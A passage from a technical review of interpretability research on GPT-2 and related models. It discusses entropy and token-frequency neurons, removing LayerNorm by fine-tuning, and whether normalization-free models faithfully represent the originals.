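L5H1 might be passing on a specific token or a general signal that the text is repeating. To test which, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average over the repeated halves, which removes the information about particular tokens. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to 8, so most of its response seems to come from a general signal. But adding the same averages during the first half, when nothing was repeating, barely raised the activation, so other components must also contribute. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution to the activation was not especially strong and often had the wrong sign. A head in the last layer and the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 contributed more, so the signal probably passes through them, but the full circuit is unknown.

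### Neurons that act on the logits directly

Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of last-layer neurons that affect confidence, called token frequency neurons. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data. Without information from the context, a model does best by predicting tokens at their overall frequencies. In Pythia 410M, whose training data are public, less confident predictions were closer to those frequencies.

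To isolate a neuron's effect through token frequency, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the neuron's activation with its mean and then restored the logits' original component along the frequency direction. If restoring this component undid most of the change in loss, the neuron acted mainly through token frequency. In GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, this direction accounted for about 60 percent of the effect of the strongest such neurons.

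Unlike an entropy neuron, a token frequency neuron keeps most of its effect when the scale is frozen. It writes directions that the unembedding responds to, so direct logit attribution can detect it.

Token frequency neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves predictions toward the overall token frequencies because the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. The neuron raised the entropy of correct predictions on ordinary text. On repeated text, clipping it raised the entropy, so there the neuron had been making the model more confident.

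Later research suggests that frequency effects involve many neurons. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, identified neurons that influence the prediction of rare tokens exceptionally strongly. These neurons tend to activate together, and their influence develops gradually during training from a uniform starting state. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) concludes that models process rare tokens across the network rather than in a separate module.

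### Context against memorized knowledge

Because of the link to induction heads, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) asked in *Context Copying Modulation* whether entropy neurons hold back copying when a text contradicts what a model has learned. They used prompts that contain a false statement followed by its opening words, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the context, answer "France" from memory, or give another answer. The researchers replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average and counted how many answers changed from one of these three types to another. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of last-layer neurons.

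The evidence does not fully support their conclusion that entropy neurons suppress copying. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed category, and the percentages of memorized answers and of other answers that became copies. Averages for random neurons are in parentheses.

| Model | Changed category | Memorized → copied | Other → copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) |
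| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) |

Removing the entropy neurons changed the category of at most 1 percent of answers, which was still more than removing most of the random sets did (91st to 99th percentile). In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, however, it turned fewer memorized answers into copies than removing random neurons did. The clear increase in four of the models was among answers that had been neither copied nor memorized.

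The experiment also can't show that the scale caused these changes. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's top token as its answer. In Mistral and Llama 3, which have no offset or bias at the output, changing the final scale alone can't alter which token ranks first. The changes in those models must come from the small direct effects that these neurons still have on the logits, which can decide between two nearly tied tokens.

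Tighidet and colleagues also found that in Llama 3, the neurons with low LogitVar and high $\rho$ have smaller output weights than the other neurons, whereas in GPT-2 they have larger ones. A search for entropy neurons that begins with large weights would miss these neurons in Llama 3, so the researchers dropped that criterion. But a neuron with small weights lengthens the stream much only if its activation is large or the stream already points the same way, and Tighidet and colleagues did not measure how far these neurons change the scale.

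### How much entropy neurons matter

Entropy neurons have a small average effect on the loss. Baroni and colleagues, who call them confidence neurons, ablated the three strongest ones in the original GPT-2 medium, which lowered the entropy by over 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. One would expect this if the temperature is well adjusted, because a slight change near the best temperature has opposite effects on the loss for right and wrong predictions, and these almost cancel. Entropy neurons could therefore matter for individual predictions while barely affecting the average loss. A normalization-free model can't use them to adjust its confidence through the final scale, because that scale is constant.

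It is also unclear whether entropy neurons explain why some models are more confident than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. In each model, it identifies entropy neurons as the ten with the lowest LogitVar among the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. The base and post-trained models had largely the same ten, with similar weights, and the study concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the differences in confidence. That conclusion is too strong because the study compares only weights. After post-training, the same neuron may activate more strongly, or the rest of the residual stream may have a smaller norm, and either would change the temperature.

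Studying individual neurons could also miss much of the mechanism. The temperature factor $T$ depends on everything in the effective null space, and attention heads, earlier MLPs and the embeddings can all write there. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron with the opposite effect was in the second-to-last layer. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) tracks the confidence of several open models through their layers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It reports a phase in the later layers in which the models adjust their confidence, so the last MLP may be only the final part of a longer process.

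The null space may have other uses. Stolfo and colleagues cite work by Cancedda (2024) that connects the weakest directions of the unembedding with attention sinks, which are tokens that many heads attend to without taking much information from them. A researcher could measure the null space's total effect without choosing any neurons, by fixing the null-space part of the final stream vector at its average length and checking how well the model's probabilities still match its accuracy.

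The evidence also comes from fairly small and old models. Stolfo and colleagues studied models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Tighidet and colleagues studied models with up to 8 billion. Some newer designs would change the mechanism. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalize each MLP's output, so a neuron can't increase the residual stream's norm simply by activating more strongly. It can only turn the MLP's output further toward the null space, which also shrinks what the other neurons in the layer contribute.

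Entropy neurons affect the probability of the next token, which may differ from the confidence that a model expresses in words, such as "I'm 90 percent sure". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes one possible account, in which the stated confidence is a readout of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Even if that account is right, the model could not read off how last-layer entropy neurons changed those probabilities, because no later layer receives the output of the last MLP. These neurons can influence the rest of a response only through the token that the model picks.

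## Removing normalization from trained models by fine-tuning

If a model's scales were constant, analyzing it with frozen scales would introduce no error. Researchers have turned GPT-2 into such a model by fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training for a short time. During this training, they replace one scale after another with a constant, and the weights adapt to each change. The normalization layers of the resulting normalization-free model are affine maps that fold completely into the neighboring weights.

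### Why the scales can't all change at once

Heimersheim couldn't repair GPT-2 small by fine-tuning after replacing all its normalization scales with constants at once. The likely cause is a feedback loop that layer normalization prevents when it computes its scales from the activations.

Suppose a vector arrives at a normalization layer 10 percent too long. If the layer computes its scale from the vector, the scale is also 10 percent larger, so the heads and neurons after it get their usual input. If the layer divides by a constant, their input is 10 percent too large, and some of them respond by much more than 10 percent. For example, if a neuron's weights contribute 2 and its bias contributes $-1.5$, its activation function normally receives 0.5. When the weights contribute 2.2 instead, it receives 0.7, an increase of 40 percent. Attention scores multiply a query by a key, so they grow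 by about 21 percent. These layers then write too much to the residual stream, and the next layer starts with a larger error.

Training becomes less stable for a related reason. A live scale shrinks gradients when the stream vector is longer and removes the part of the gradient along that vector. A constant scale does neither, so gradients can grow as they pass backward through many layers, and a single update can ruin the weights.

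When a researcher fixes only one scale, all later normalization layers still rescale their inputs to the standard length, which keeps the error from building up. The loss jumps, a few training steps reverse most of the increase, and the researcher can then fix the next scale.

### GPT-2 small

Heimersheim calculated his constants from 16 texts in OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Each normalization layer had a separate constant for the first token, whose scale is far larger than that of other tokens. End-of-text markers, which separate documents within a training sequence, also have large scales, so he gave them the first-token constant too, though this was necessary only for the value path.

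He also split the normalization layer before attention into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, so he could fix their scales at different times. The value path was more sensitive to a constant scale, and training was more stable when he fixed its scale later. This is probably because the softmax limits the damage from wrong queries and keys. Attention weights add up to 1, so wrong scores can make a head attend to the wrong tokens, but they can't make its output longer than the longest vector it could have moved. A wrong scale in the value path can lengthen the output directly.

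His best run took 1,200 training steps of 491,520 tokens each:

1. For the first 200 steps, he kept every scale live.
2. From step 200, he fixed the scale before one MLP every 20 steps, working from the first block to the last.
3. From step 440, he did the same for the queries and keys.
4. From step 680, he fixed the scales of the values, one block every 30 steps.
5. At step 1,040, he fixed the scale before the unembedding.
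6. At step 1,060, he dropped the special constant for end-of-text markers, and at step 1,160 the one for the first token. From then on, each layer used a single constant at every position.

Most of his runs took about 1,000 steps, which is roughly 500 million tokens and two hours on one A100 GPU.

To separate the effect of removing normalization from the effect of extra training, Heimersheim fine-tuned a control model for the same number of steps with its normalization intact. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText and The Pile and, in the last column, the accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings for a short passage.

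| GPT-2 small | OpenWebText | The Pile | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| Normalization-free | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

The normalization-free model beats the original on OpenWebText only because it has just trained on that kind of text. Compared with the control, its loss is 0.034 higher on OpenWebText and 0.050 higher on The Pile, so the probability it gives to the correct next token is on average 3 to 5 percent lower. Heimersheim estimated from scaling laws that a gap of 0.05 is about the same as the loss from shrinking a model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. He considers this too much for a commercial model but acceptable for a research model.

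The HellaSwag scores add little evidence, because all three models score near 30 percent and guessing would give 25 percent. Heimersheim's text compares the normalization-free model's 29.5 percent with 30.0 percent for the original, but 30.0 is the control's score. The original scored almost the same as the normalization-free model.

Other runs show that a model can sometimes recover from a more sudden removal inside the blocks if the final normalization layer stays active for a while. In one run, Heimersheim fixed the scales of all the MLP, query-key and value paths together at step 50, but kept the special constants for unusual tokens until step 200 and the final normalization layer until step 300. This model recovered, although its loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1. In another run, he spread the removals as widely as possible, which avoided the large jumps in loss but gave a slightly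 worse final model than his best schedule (a loss of 3.006 against 3.000). In the two runs where he lowered the learning rate over time, the loss began to rise again near the end, long after the last removal, and he doesn't know why.

According to the post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, the released model keeps its LayerNorm layers but disables normalization by setting their $\epsilon$ to $10^{12}$. The layers divide by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$, which is about one million for any realistic vector, and larger gains can compensate for this constant factor. Standard GPT-2 software can therefore run the model without changes. But TransformerLens overwrites $\epsilon$ when it loads a model, so the user has to set it to $10^{12}$ again. With the usual tiny $\epsilon$, the layers would go back to dividing by each vector's own standard deviation.

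### GPT-2 medium, large and XL

A year later, Baroni and colleagues found that this procedure also worked on GPT-2 medium but failed on the large and XL models, where the gradients exploded. They blamed mismatches between the constants and the true scales, and changed how they chose the constants.

Heimersheim calculated his constants before fine-tuning began, but scales drift as the weights change. Baroni and colleagues recalculated the average scale on every batch and fixed it only when they removed the normalization. For the two largest models, only 28 or 18 sequences fit into GPU memory at once, so a single unusual batch could distort the average. They solved this with an exponential moving average, which shifts the estimate slightly with each new batch.

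They also found that Heimersheim's code had not applied the special treatment of the first token correctly. Fixing the bug made the removal smoother, but taking the special constants away at the end almost always caused a jump in loss from which the model never recovered. They therefore gave up the special constants and trained the model to make its scales more equal, by adding a penalty to the loss:

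$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b,s}\big[(\sigma_{b,s} - \hat\sigma)^2\big].$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the scale at position $s$ of text $b$ before the unembedding, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average over ordinary positions in the batch, excluding first tokens and end-of-text markers. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0.1 for the two smaller models to 0.01 for XL. The penalty applies only to the scale at the final normalization layer, since the stream at every position passes through it. The penalty fell quickly once fine-tuning began, so the models easily learned to produce vectors of more similar length.

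The order of removal stayed the same. The table gives the training steps at which Baroni and colleagues fixed each group of scales, the step they took the final model from, and the computing time.

| GPT-2 model | Blocks | MLP | Queries and keys | Values | Final scale | Model taken at step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 20–42 | 44–66 | 68–101 | 104 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 24 | 20–66 | 68–114 | 116–185 | 188 | 500 | 3.5 |
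| Large | 36 | 30–170 | 174–314 | 318–528 | 534 | 600 | 8 |
| XL | 48 | 50–238 | 242–430 | 434–716 | 722 | 800 | 26 |

At about half a million tokens per step, GPT-2 small needed 157 million tokens and XL needed 413 million. XL used 2.6 times as much text but has 12 times as many parameters, and Baroni and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could extend to larger models. The growth in tokens depends partly on the schedules they chose. They fix three scales per block plus the final one, which makes 37 removals in the small model and 145 in XL, so the number of steps follows the model's depth more than its size. Computing time rose by a factor of 17, although the two larger models also ran on GPUs with more memory. Baroni and colleagues write that compute seems to grow exponentially while data grows more slowly than the number of parameters, but that they don't have enough evidence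 to be confident of either trend.

Fine-tuning remained fragile. The loss jumped most when they removed the MLP scales, which came first, but most complete failures happened while they were removing the value scales, when gradients exploded over several steps or in a single one. Larger batches, lower learning rates and longer gaps between removals helped, though they often had to restart from checkpoints. In some runs they could remove all the MLP scales at once, and then all the query-key scales at once, but they always needed gaps between removals of the value scales. This fits the idea that errors in the value path are the most dangerous because they directly lengthen the residual stream vectors.

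### The loss that remains

Baroni and colleagues compared each normalization-free model with the original and with a control. The control was fine-tuned for the same number of steps at the same learning rates, but it kept its normalization and trained without the penalty. The filtered version of The Pile leaves out every sequence containing a token that never occurs in OpenWebText.

| Model | Version | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
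|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| | Control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| | Normalization-free | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Medium | Original | 2.815 | 2.516 | 2.539 |
| | Control | 2.739 | 2.575 | 2.572 |
| | Normalization-free | 2.764 | 2.658 | 2.635 |
| Large | Original | 2.662 | 2.532 | 2.435 |
| | Control | 2.624 | 2.623 | 2.507 |
| | Normalization-free | 2.638 | 2.750 | 2.516 |
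| XL | Original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
| | Control | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| | Normalization-free | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |

On filtered text, the normalization-free models have losses 0.009 to 0.065 higher than their controls. The paper reports larger gaps of 0.025 to 0.096 because it compares each normalization-free model with the best baseline, which on this text is always the original model. These larger gaps therefore include the harm from fine-tuning on OpenWebText. Baroni and colleagues' post lists them next to the control's losses, which makes them easy to misread.

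The average loss of 130 for GPT-2 XL comes from three of the 10,000 test sequences. These contain about 3,000 of the 10.2 million test tokens, so the average loss on them must be roughly 400,000. All three include tokens or combinations of tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as a tab or a form feed after a line break. In one, a piece of Go code, the loss first passes 50 at a tab and later reaches about 600,000 at a single token. The model behaves normally on the rest of The Pile. Its median loss is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original.

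A loss of 600,000 means the model gave some wrong token a logit at least about 600,000 higher than the correct one. This can't happen when the final scale is computed from the input, because the vector that reaches the unembedding then always has the same length, which limits how far apart two logits can be. With constant scales, an extremely long vector produces extremely large logits. GPT-2 large's loss also exceeds its control's by 0.127 on the unfiltered text, but by only 0.009 on the filtered text. The normalization-free models are therefore risky to use on code and other text with unusual formatting.

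Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the remaining gap, but it stayed about the same. They conclude that LayerNorm gives a small benefit that further training can't replace. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the gap depends on the procedure. On OpenWebText, Heimersheim's slower schedule left GPT-2 small 0.034 behind its control, and the faster one left it 0.067 behind. On The Pile, the slower schedule left the larger gap, 0.050 compared with 0.034. The control also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the penalty on unequal scales, since it trained without that penalty.

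### A narrower claim

In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Two months later, in a workshop version, they claimed only that it is not essential at inference. In the ICLR 2026 version, Baroni, Khara and colleagues limited this claim to the models they had tested and changed the title to *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because their published losses come from a single 2019 model family.

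In the conference presentation, Baroni and colleagues add an evaluation on standard benchmarks and report that the normalization-free models closely match the originals. Their open questions include what causes the instability and whether removal works "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". In their 2025 post, they said that they had adapted their code to Pythia models but had run out of time. The later mention of Pythia suggests that they have since had some success, but it's unclear with how large a model, because the Pythia family ranges from tens of millions to 12 billion parameters.

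### Fading normalization out

Heimersheim had briefly tried another approach, in which the divisor is a mixture of the live scale and the constant, and the constant's share slowly grows. Kanavalau and colleagues developed a version of this idea, called TaperNorm, which mixes the outputs. For RMSNorm, the layer computes

$$g\,\frac{\gamma\odot x}{r(x)} + (1-g)\,c\,(\tilde\gamma\odot x).$$

The gate $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls smoothly to 0, which leaves multiplication by the constant $c$ and the learned gains $\tilde\gamma$. All the normalization layers to be removed share this gate. Baroni and colleagues instead freeze as many as 145 scales separately, and each freeze slightly disturbs the model.

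Kanavalau and colleagues choose $c$ so that the two halves of the formula agree as closely as possible just before the gate begins to fall. This gives

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\gamma\odot x|^2/r(x)\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\gamma\odot x|^2\,\big]},$$

an average of $1/r$ in which long vectors count for more. For example, if half the vectors have a scale of 1 and half a scale of 3, and every gain is 1, then $c$ is $(1+3)/(1+9) = 0.4$. This is the same as dividing by 2.5, whereas the method of Baroni and colleagues would divide by the plain average of 2. The larger divisor reduces the danger from long vectors but makes short ones too small.

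They tested TaperNorm by training eight-layer models with 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The gate stayed at 1 for the first 5 percent of training and then fell to 0 by the end. Removing every normalization layer except the final one made the loss 0.7 to 1.5 percent higher than with ordinary RMSNorm, averaged over six runs of each size. Removing the final one as well made it 0.8 to 1.8 percent higher, but the average for one model size excludes a run with an unusually high loss. Every layer still used normalization early in training, so these results don't show that transformers can learn without it.

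### The special role of the final normalization layer

Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final normalization layer is the hardest to remove. When the layer computes its scale from the current input, lengthening the final residual stream vector doesn't change the logits, so training doesn't push it to grow. Without the layer, the logits grow in proportion to the vector's length. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2 and 0, and the first is correct. The loss is 0.127. Doubling the vector's length changes the logits to 4 and 0 and lowers the loss to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text.

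Kanavalau and colleagues prove that whenever the correct token already ranks first, a small training step on the last vector makes it longer. They call the resulting growth logit chasing. The proof doesn't cover tokens that the model gets wrong, where a longer vector can increase the loss. If the other token in the example were correct, doubling the vector would raise the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. The proof therefore doesn't show that the vectors must grow without limit, but the logits did grow rapidly when Kanavalau and colleagues removed the final normalization layer from their TinyStories models without replacing it.

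Kanavalau and colleagues stopped most of this growth with a penalty on the scale of the last stream vector, much like the one that Baroni and colleagues use. Baroni and colleagues compare each scale with the average of the current batch, so if all the vectors doubled in length, the target would double too. Kanavalau and colleagues instead fix the target when the gate begins to fall, so it stays the same even if all the vectors grow. With this penalty, the gradients in models without any normalization were about as large as in models that kept the final normalization layer.

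They also applied the method to GPT-2, using OpenWebText and the settings of Baroni and colleagues. The table gives each method's increase in loss over the fine-tuned control, so a negative number means the loss was lower.

| Model | Text | Baroni and colleagues, all removed | Kanavalau and colleagues, final layer kept | Kanavalau and colleagues, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | +0.067 | +0.046 | +0.056 |
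| | The Pile, filtered | +0.065 | +0.026 | +0.030 |
| Medium | OpenWebText | +0.025 | +0.016 | +0.033 |
| | The Pile, filtered | +0.063 | +0.021 | +0.047 |
| Large | OpenWebText | +0.014 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| | The Pile, filtered | +0.009 | −0.016 | −0.026 |
| XL | OpenWebText | +0.025 | +0.035 | +0.051 |
| | The Pile, filtered | +0.017 | +0.002 | +0.018 |

Kanavalau and colleagues used Baroni and colleagues' controls instead of training their own, so small differences could come from details of the training. The numbers for GPT-2 large are negative because fine-tuning raised the control's loss on the filtered text from 2.435 to 2.507. The two tapered models, at 2.491 and 2.481, are also worse than the original, so the negative numbers don't mean that removing normalization improves a model. Neither method is clearly better at removing all the normalization layers, but keeping the final one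 usually lowers the loss a little.

Their fully normalization-free GPT-2 XL has a loss of 2.650 on the unfiltered Pile, and the version that keeps normalization in the final layer has a loss of 2.530. Removing normalization from GPT-2 XL therefore does not inevitably cause the failures on those three sequences.

If fine-tuning removes every layer norm except the final one, normalization no longer interferes with paths between layers, but an input-dependent scale still divides the activations before the unembedding. Direct logit attribution therefore still has to freeze that scale, and entropy neurons can still act through it. Removing the final layer norm as well raises the loss slightly more and makes training less stable, but the outputs of heads and MLPs have a fixed direct effect on the logits only once it is gone.

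### Replacements that are still nonlinear

Some researchers call their models normalization-free even though they replace normalization with another nonlinearity. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh, which applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each entry of the vector separately, where $\alpha$ is a learned number. They noticed that plotting a LayerNorm layer's outputs against its inputs often gives an S-shaped curve much like tanh, and they report that their models perform as well as those with normalization, or better. Kanavalau and colleagues also mention a later variant, Derf, which uses the error function, another S-shaped curve.

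These functions solve one problem that normalization causes. They act on each entry separately, so what one component writes to the second entry has no effect on the first. In the RMSNorm example at the start, $b = (0, 40)$ cut the contribution of $a = (3, 0)$ to about an eighth. With Dynamic Tanh, $b$ would not change that contribution.

But the contributions to a single entry still don't add linearly. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a component that writes 1 to an entry would give an output of 0.46 by itself, and one that writes 3 would give 0.91. Together they give 0.96 instead of 1.37, because the curve flattens as the input grows. No matrix can reproduce this for all inputs, so we can't fold the layer into its neighbors as we could a constant scale.

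Dynamic Tanh is also more complicated to freeze than LayerNorm. A researcher can make a LayerNorm layer linear on a given text by saving one number per token position. For Dynamic Tanh, the ratio of output to input differs from entry to entry, so a model as wide as GPT-2 small would need 768 numbers per position. Baroni and colleagues see Dynamic Tanh as confirmation that language models can work without LayerNorm, but they also object that it is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands.

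Other methods use neither normalization nor a replacement nonlinearity. Kanavalau and colleagues cite ReZero, which multiplies each layer's output by a learned number that starts at zero, so that deep networks stay stable when training begins. After training, this number is a constant that folds into the weights. Before 2024, the only language models without normalization that interpretability researchers had were tiny. Heimersheim names TinyModel, a four-layer model that Noa Nabeshima trained on TinyStories. Baroni and colleagues expect training from scratch without normalization to work only for small language models, so they start from models already trained with it.

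### RMSNorm and larger models

Both GPT-2 procedures start from LayerNorm, but most recent open models use RMSNorm. The only documented removal of RMSNorm seems to be the TinyStories experiment by Kanavalau and colleagues. Its largest model has 30 million parameters and lost its normalization during its original training, not afterwards. The algebra is no obstacle, because with a constant scale RMSNorm is even simpler than LayerNorm and only multiplies each entry by a fixed number.

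The difficulties are more likely to come from the size and design of newer models. Some produce enormous values in a few entries of the residual stream, and a constant scale can't adjust when these values appear or disappear. Kanavalau and colleagues say they haven't tested these conditions and that robustness to outliers and unfamiliar text remains an open question. The three sequences that broke GPT-2 XL are examples of what can go wrong. Models such as Gemma 3 also normalize layer outputs, queries and keys, so removing normalization from them would require fixing more scales in each block.

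The largest model with documented losses after the removal of all normalization is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters.

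## What normalization-free models show about the originals

A normalization-free GPT-2 predicts most text almost as well as the original, but models with similar losses can still work differently inside. Baroni and colleagues compared GPT-2 medium before and after removing its normalization. Afterward, the vectors at the first token were much shorter, fewer heads attended mainly to that token, and the model was more confident in its predictions.

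### The first token

In the normalization-free model, the first token's vector keeps a length of roughly 300 to 500 in every layer, much like the vectors at other positions, instead of growing to 3,600 in layer 3. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the change, because the vector still grew in the control model, which kept its normalization. The penalty on unequal scales encourages similar lengths, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it.

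Long vectors probably become harmful once the scales are constant. A constant that works for ordinary tokens would leave the first token's vector at least seven times too long, which would make its attention scores too large by the same factor.

Fewer heads also used the first token as an attention sink. The share that gave it at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 53.1 to 58.1) to 45.3 percent (42.0 to 48.5). Baroni and colleagues give no figure for the control, so fine-tuning may have caused part of the drop.

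This drop is small compared with the change in length, possibly because a head in the original model computes its keys from normalized vectors, so a longer vector doesn't produce a larger key. The length matters only because the part that layer 3 adds outweighs the rest of the vector and gives the first token a distinctive direction after normalization. The normalization-free model could produce a similar direction without the extra length, and many heads would still attend to the first token. Baroni and colleagues did not test this explanation and suggest only that heads may keep some bias toward the first position.

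### Overconfidence

Removing normalization from GPT-2 medium lowered the average entropy of its predictions from 2.86 to 2.53. It also raised the expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence in its predictions and how often they are right, to 0.034. The preprint gives the original model's error as 0.0019 but its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is almost certainly 0.019. The error would then have risen by about 80 percent.

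A constant final normalization scale disables entropy neurons. To find these neurons, Baroni and colleagues divided the length of each last-layer neuron's output weights by its LogitVar, which measures how unevenly the neuron affects the logits. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 scored highest in the original, the control and the normalization-free model. They then replaced the activation of each of these three neurons with its average and measured the change in loss on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. In the original model, all three replacements changed the loss, with neuron 3144 having the largest effect. The effects were smaller in the control and practically zero in the normalization-free model.

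Entropy neurons lose their effect in the normalization-free model, which supports the view that they act through the final scale. They still have large output weights there, and the unembedding still maps the directions they write in to almost nothing. If they worked by raising particular logits, their effect would have survived. Part of this result was certain in advance, because a vector that the unembedding maps to almost nothing can barely change the logits when the scale is constant. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning did not give these neurons another way to affect the output.

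Losing the three neurons explains only part of the overconfidence. Ablating all three in the original GPT-2 medium lowered its entropy by about 0.09, or a little over 3 percent, whereas removing normalization lowered it by 0.33. Other neurons and heads that write to the effective null space also lose their influence on the final scale, so the constant scale could explain more of the change than the loss of these three neurons does.

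When Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy fell to about 2.785, the same as the normalization-free model's. But the normalization-free model's loss was still about 0.06 higher, nearly the whole gap between the two models on filtered text. The normalization-free model was therefore more overconfident than the ablated control, because it was equally sure of worse predictions. In GPT-2 small, disabling entropy neurons can explain the difference in entropy but almost none of the difference in loss, which suggests that there are further causes.

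Fine-tuning may also contribute. Baroni and colleagues report entropy for the control version of GPT-2 XL but not for that of GPT-2 medium. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average loss equal to its average entropy, so the difference between the two is a rough measure of overconfidence.

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
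| Fine-tuned control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Normalization-free | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

The difference between loss and entropy grows by 0.041 from the original to the normalization-free model, but 0.036 of this also appears in the control. The normalization-free model is slightly less confident than the control. Calibration error does rise only in the normalization-free model, but by just 0.003. So fine-tuning may explain much of the large drop in GPT-2 medium's entropy, and removing normalization has little effect on confidence in GPT-2 XL.

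Logit chasing, the growth of the logits in a model without a final normalization layer, may be another cause. Kanavalau and colleagues connect it with earlier work where the same training loss produced large logits and overconfident predictions. Baroni and colleagues' penalty doesn't prevent it, because its target moves with the batch average. GPT-2 medium trained for another 312 steps after its final scale became constant. GPT-2 XL trained for only 78, at a lower learning rate, and its confidence changed much less. This fits the explanation, but the models also differ in size and in the rest of their schedules.

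Fitting a single softmax temperature to the normalization-free model would be one way to separate the possible causes of its overconfidence. If its logits are uniformly too large, this would restore its calibration. If the model lacks the per-token adjustments that entropy neurons make, a single temperature would help less. In their ICLR presentation, Baroni and colleagues still list the cause as an open question.

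### Removable does not mean unimportant

In their 2025 preprint, Baroni and colleagues inferred from the small increase in loss that LayerNorm plays no substantial role in language modeling. This conclusion follows only if several assumptions hold.

Drawing conclusions about the original models from normalization-free ones assumes that a model with nearly the same loss has lost nothing important. But average loss is a poor test of LayerNorm's one well-documented function in language models, its role in how entropy neurons work, because ablating those neurons barely changes the loss. Longer fine-tuning also failed to close the remaining gap in loss, which suggests that LayerNorm's scales contribute something.

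The conclusion also assumes that the normalization-free model works the same way as the original, but the two models differ in their weights, which fine-tuning changed, as well as their divisors. GPT-2 small fails when constants replace all its scales at once, so its original weights depend on scales computed from each input, although perhaps only to keep the activations at a normal size.

Fine-tuning could also have moved a computation from the scale to another part of the model. For example, the small network that computes XOR through the scale loses the answer when the scale is frozen. If it also had an MLP, fine-tuning could teach two of the MLP's neurons to compute XOR, and the loss would recover fully. That would show that XOR doesn't require normalization, but the original network would still have computed it through the scale.

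It is hard to tell how much of this happened in GPT-2. The loss usually recovers within a few training steps after each removal, which suggests small adjustments more than newly learned computations. But a model may already have a second mechanism for the same task that can take over quickly. Fine-tuning did not restore the entropy neurons' control over confidence, at least not fully. It may have worked against it, because the training penalty discourages differences in scale between tokens, and entropy neurons work by creating such differences.

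Finally, these models may not represent larger or newer ones, which may depend on their normalization scales in other ways. Entropy neurons may not behave uniformly even within the GPT-2 family. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the three strongest ones in GPT-2 XL raised its confidence "rather than" lowering it, implying that the smaller models did the opposite. But the ablation also raised confidence in GPT-2 medium, so the reported direction must be wrong for one of the two models.

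The experiments support the conclusion that, in GPT-2, any computation that depends on the normalization scales varying with the input either matters little for the average loss or is easy for the rest of the model to replace. This justifies using a normalization-free GPT-2 as a language model, but not treating the original model's scales as constants.

The researchers' wording has moved toward this position. In 2024, Heimersheim took his results for GPT-2 small as evidence that LayerNorm layers "do not play a crucial role in transformer models" at inference. In the ICLR 2026 version, Baroni and colleagues made a narrower claim that covers only the models they tested and also corrects what the earlier claims said. LayerNorm's role is what it does in the original model, but the experiments tested whether a fine-tuned version can do without it.

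### Do circuits carry over to the original?

Baroni and colleagues suggest that researchers can study a normalization-free model as a proxy for the original, because the two have similar internals. They advise caution because the similarity is not exact.

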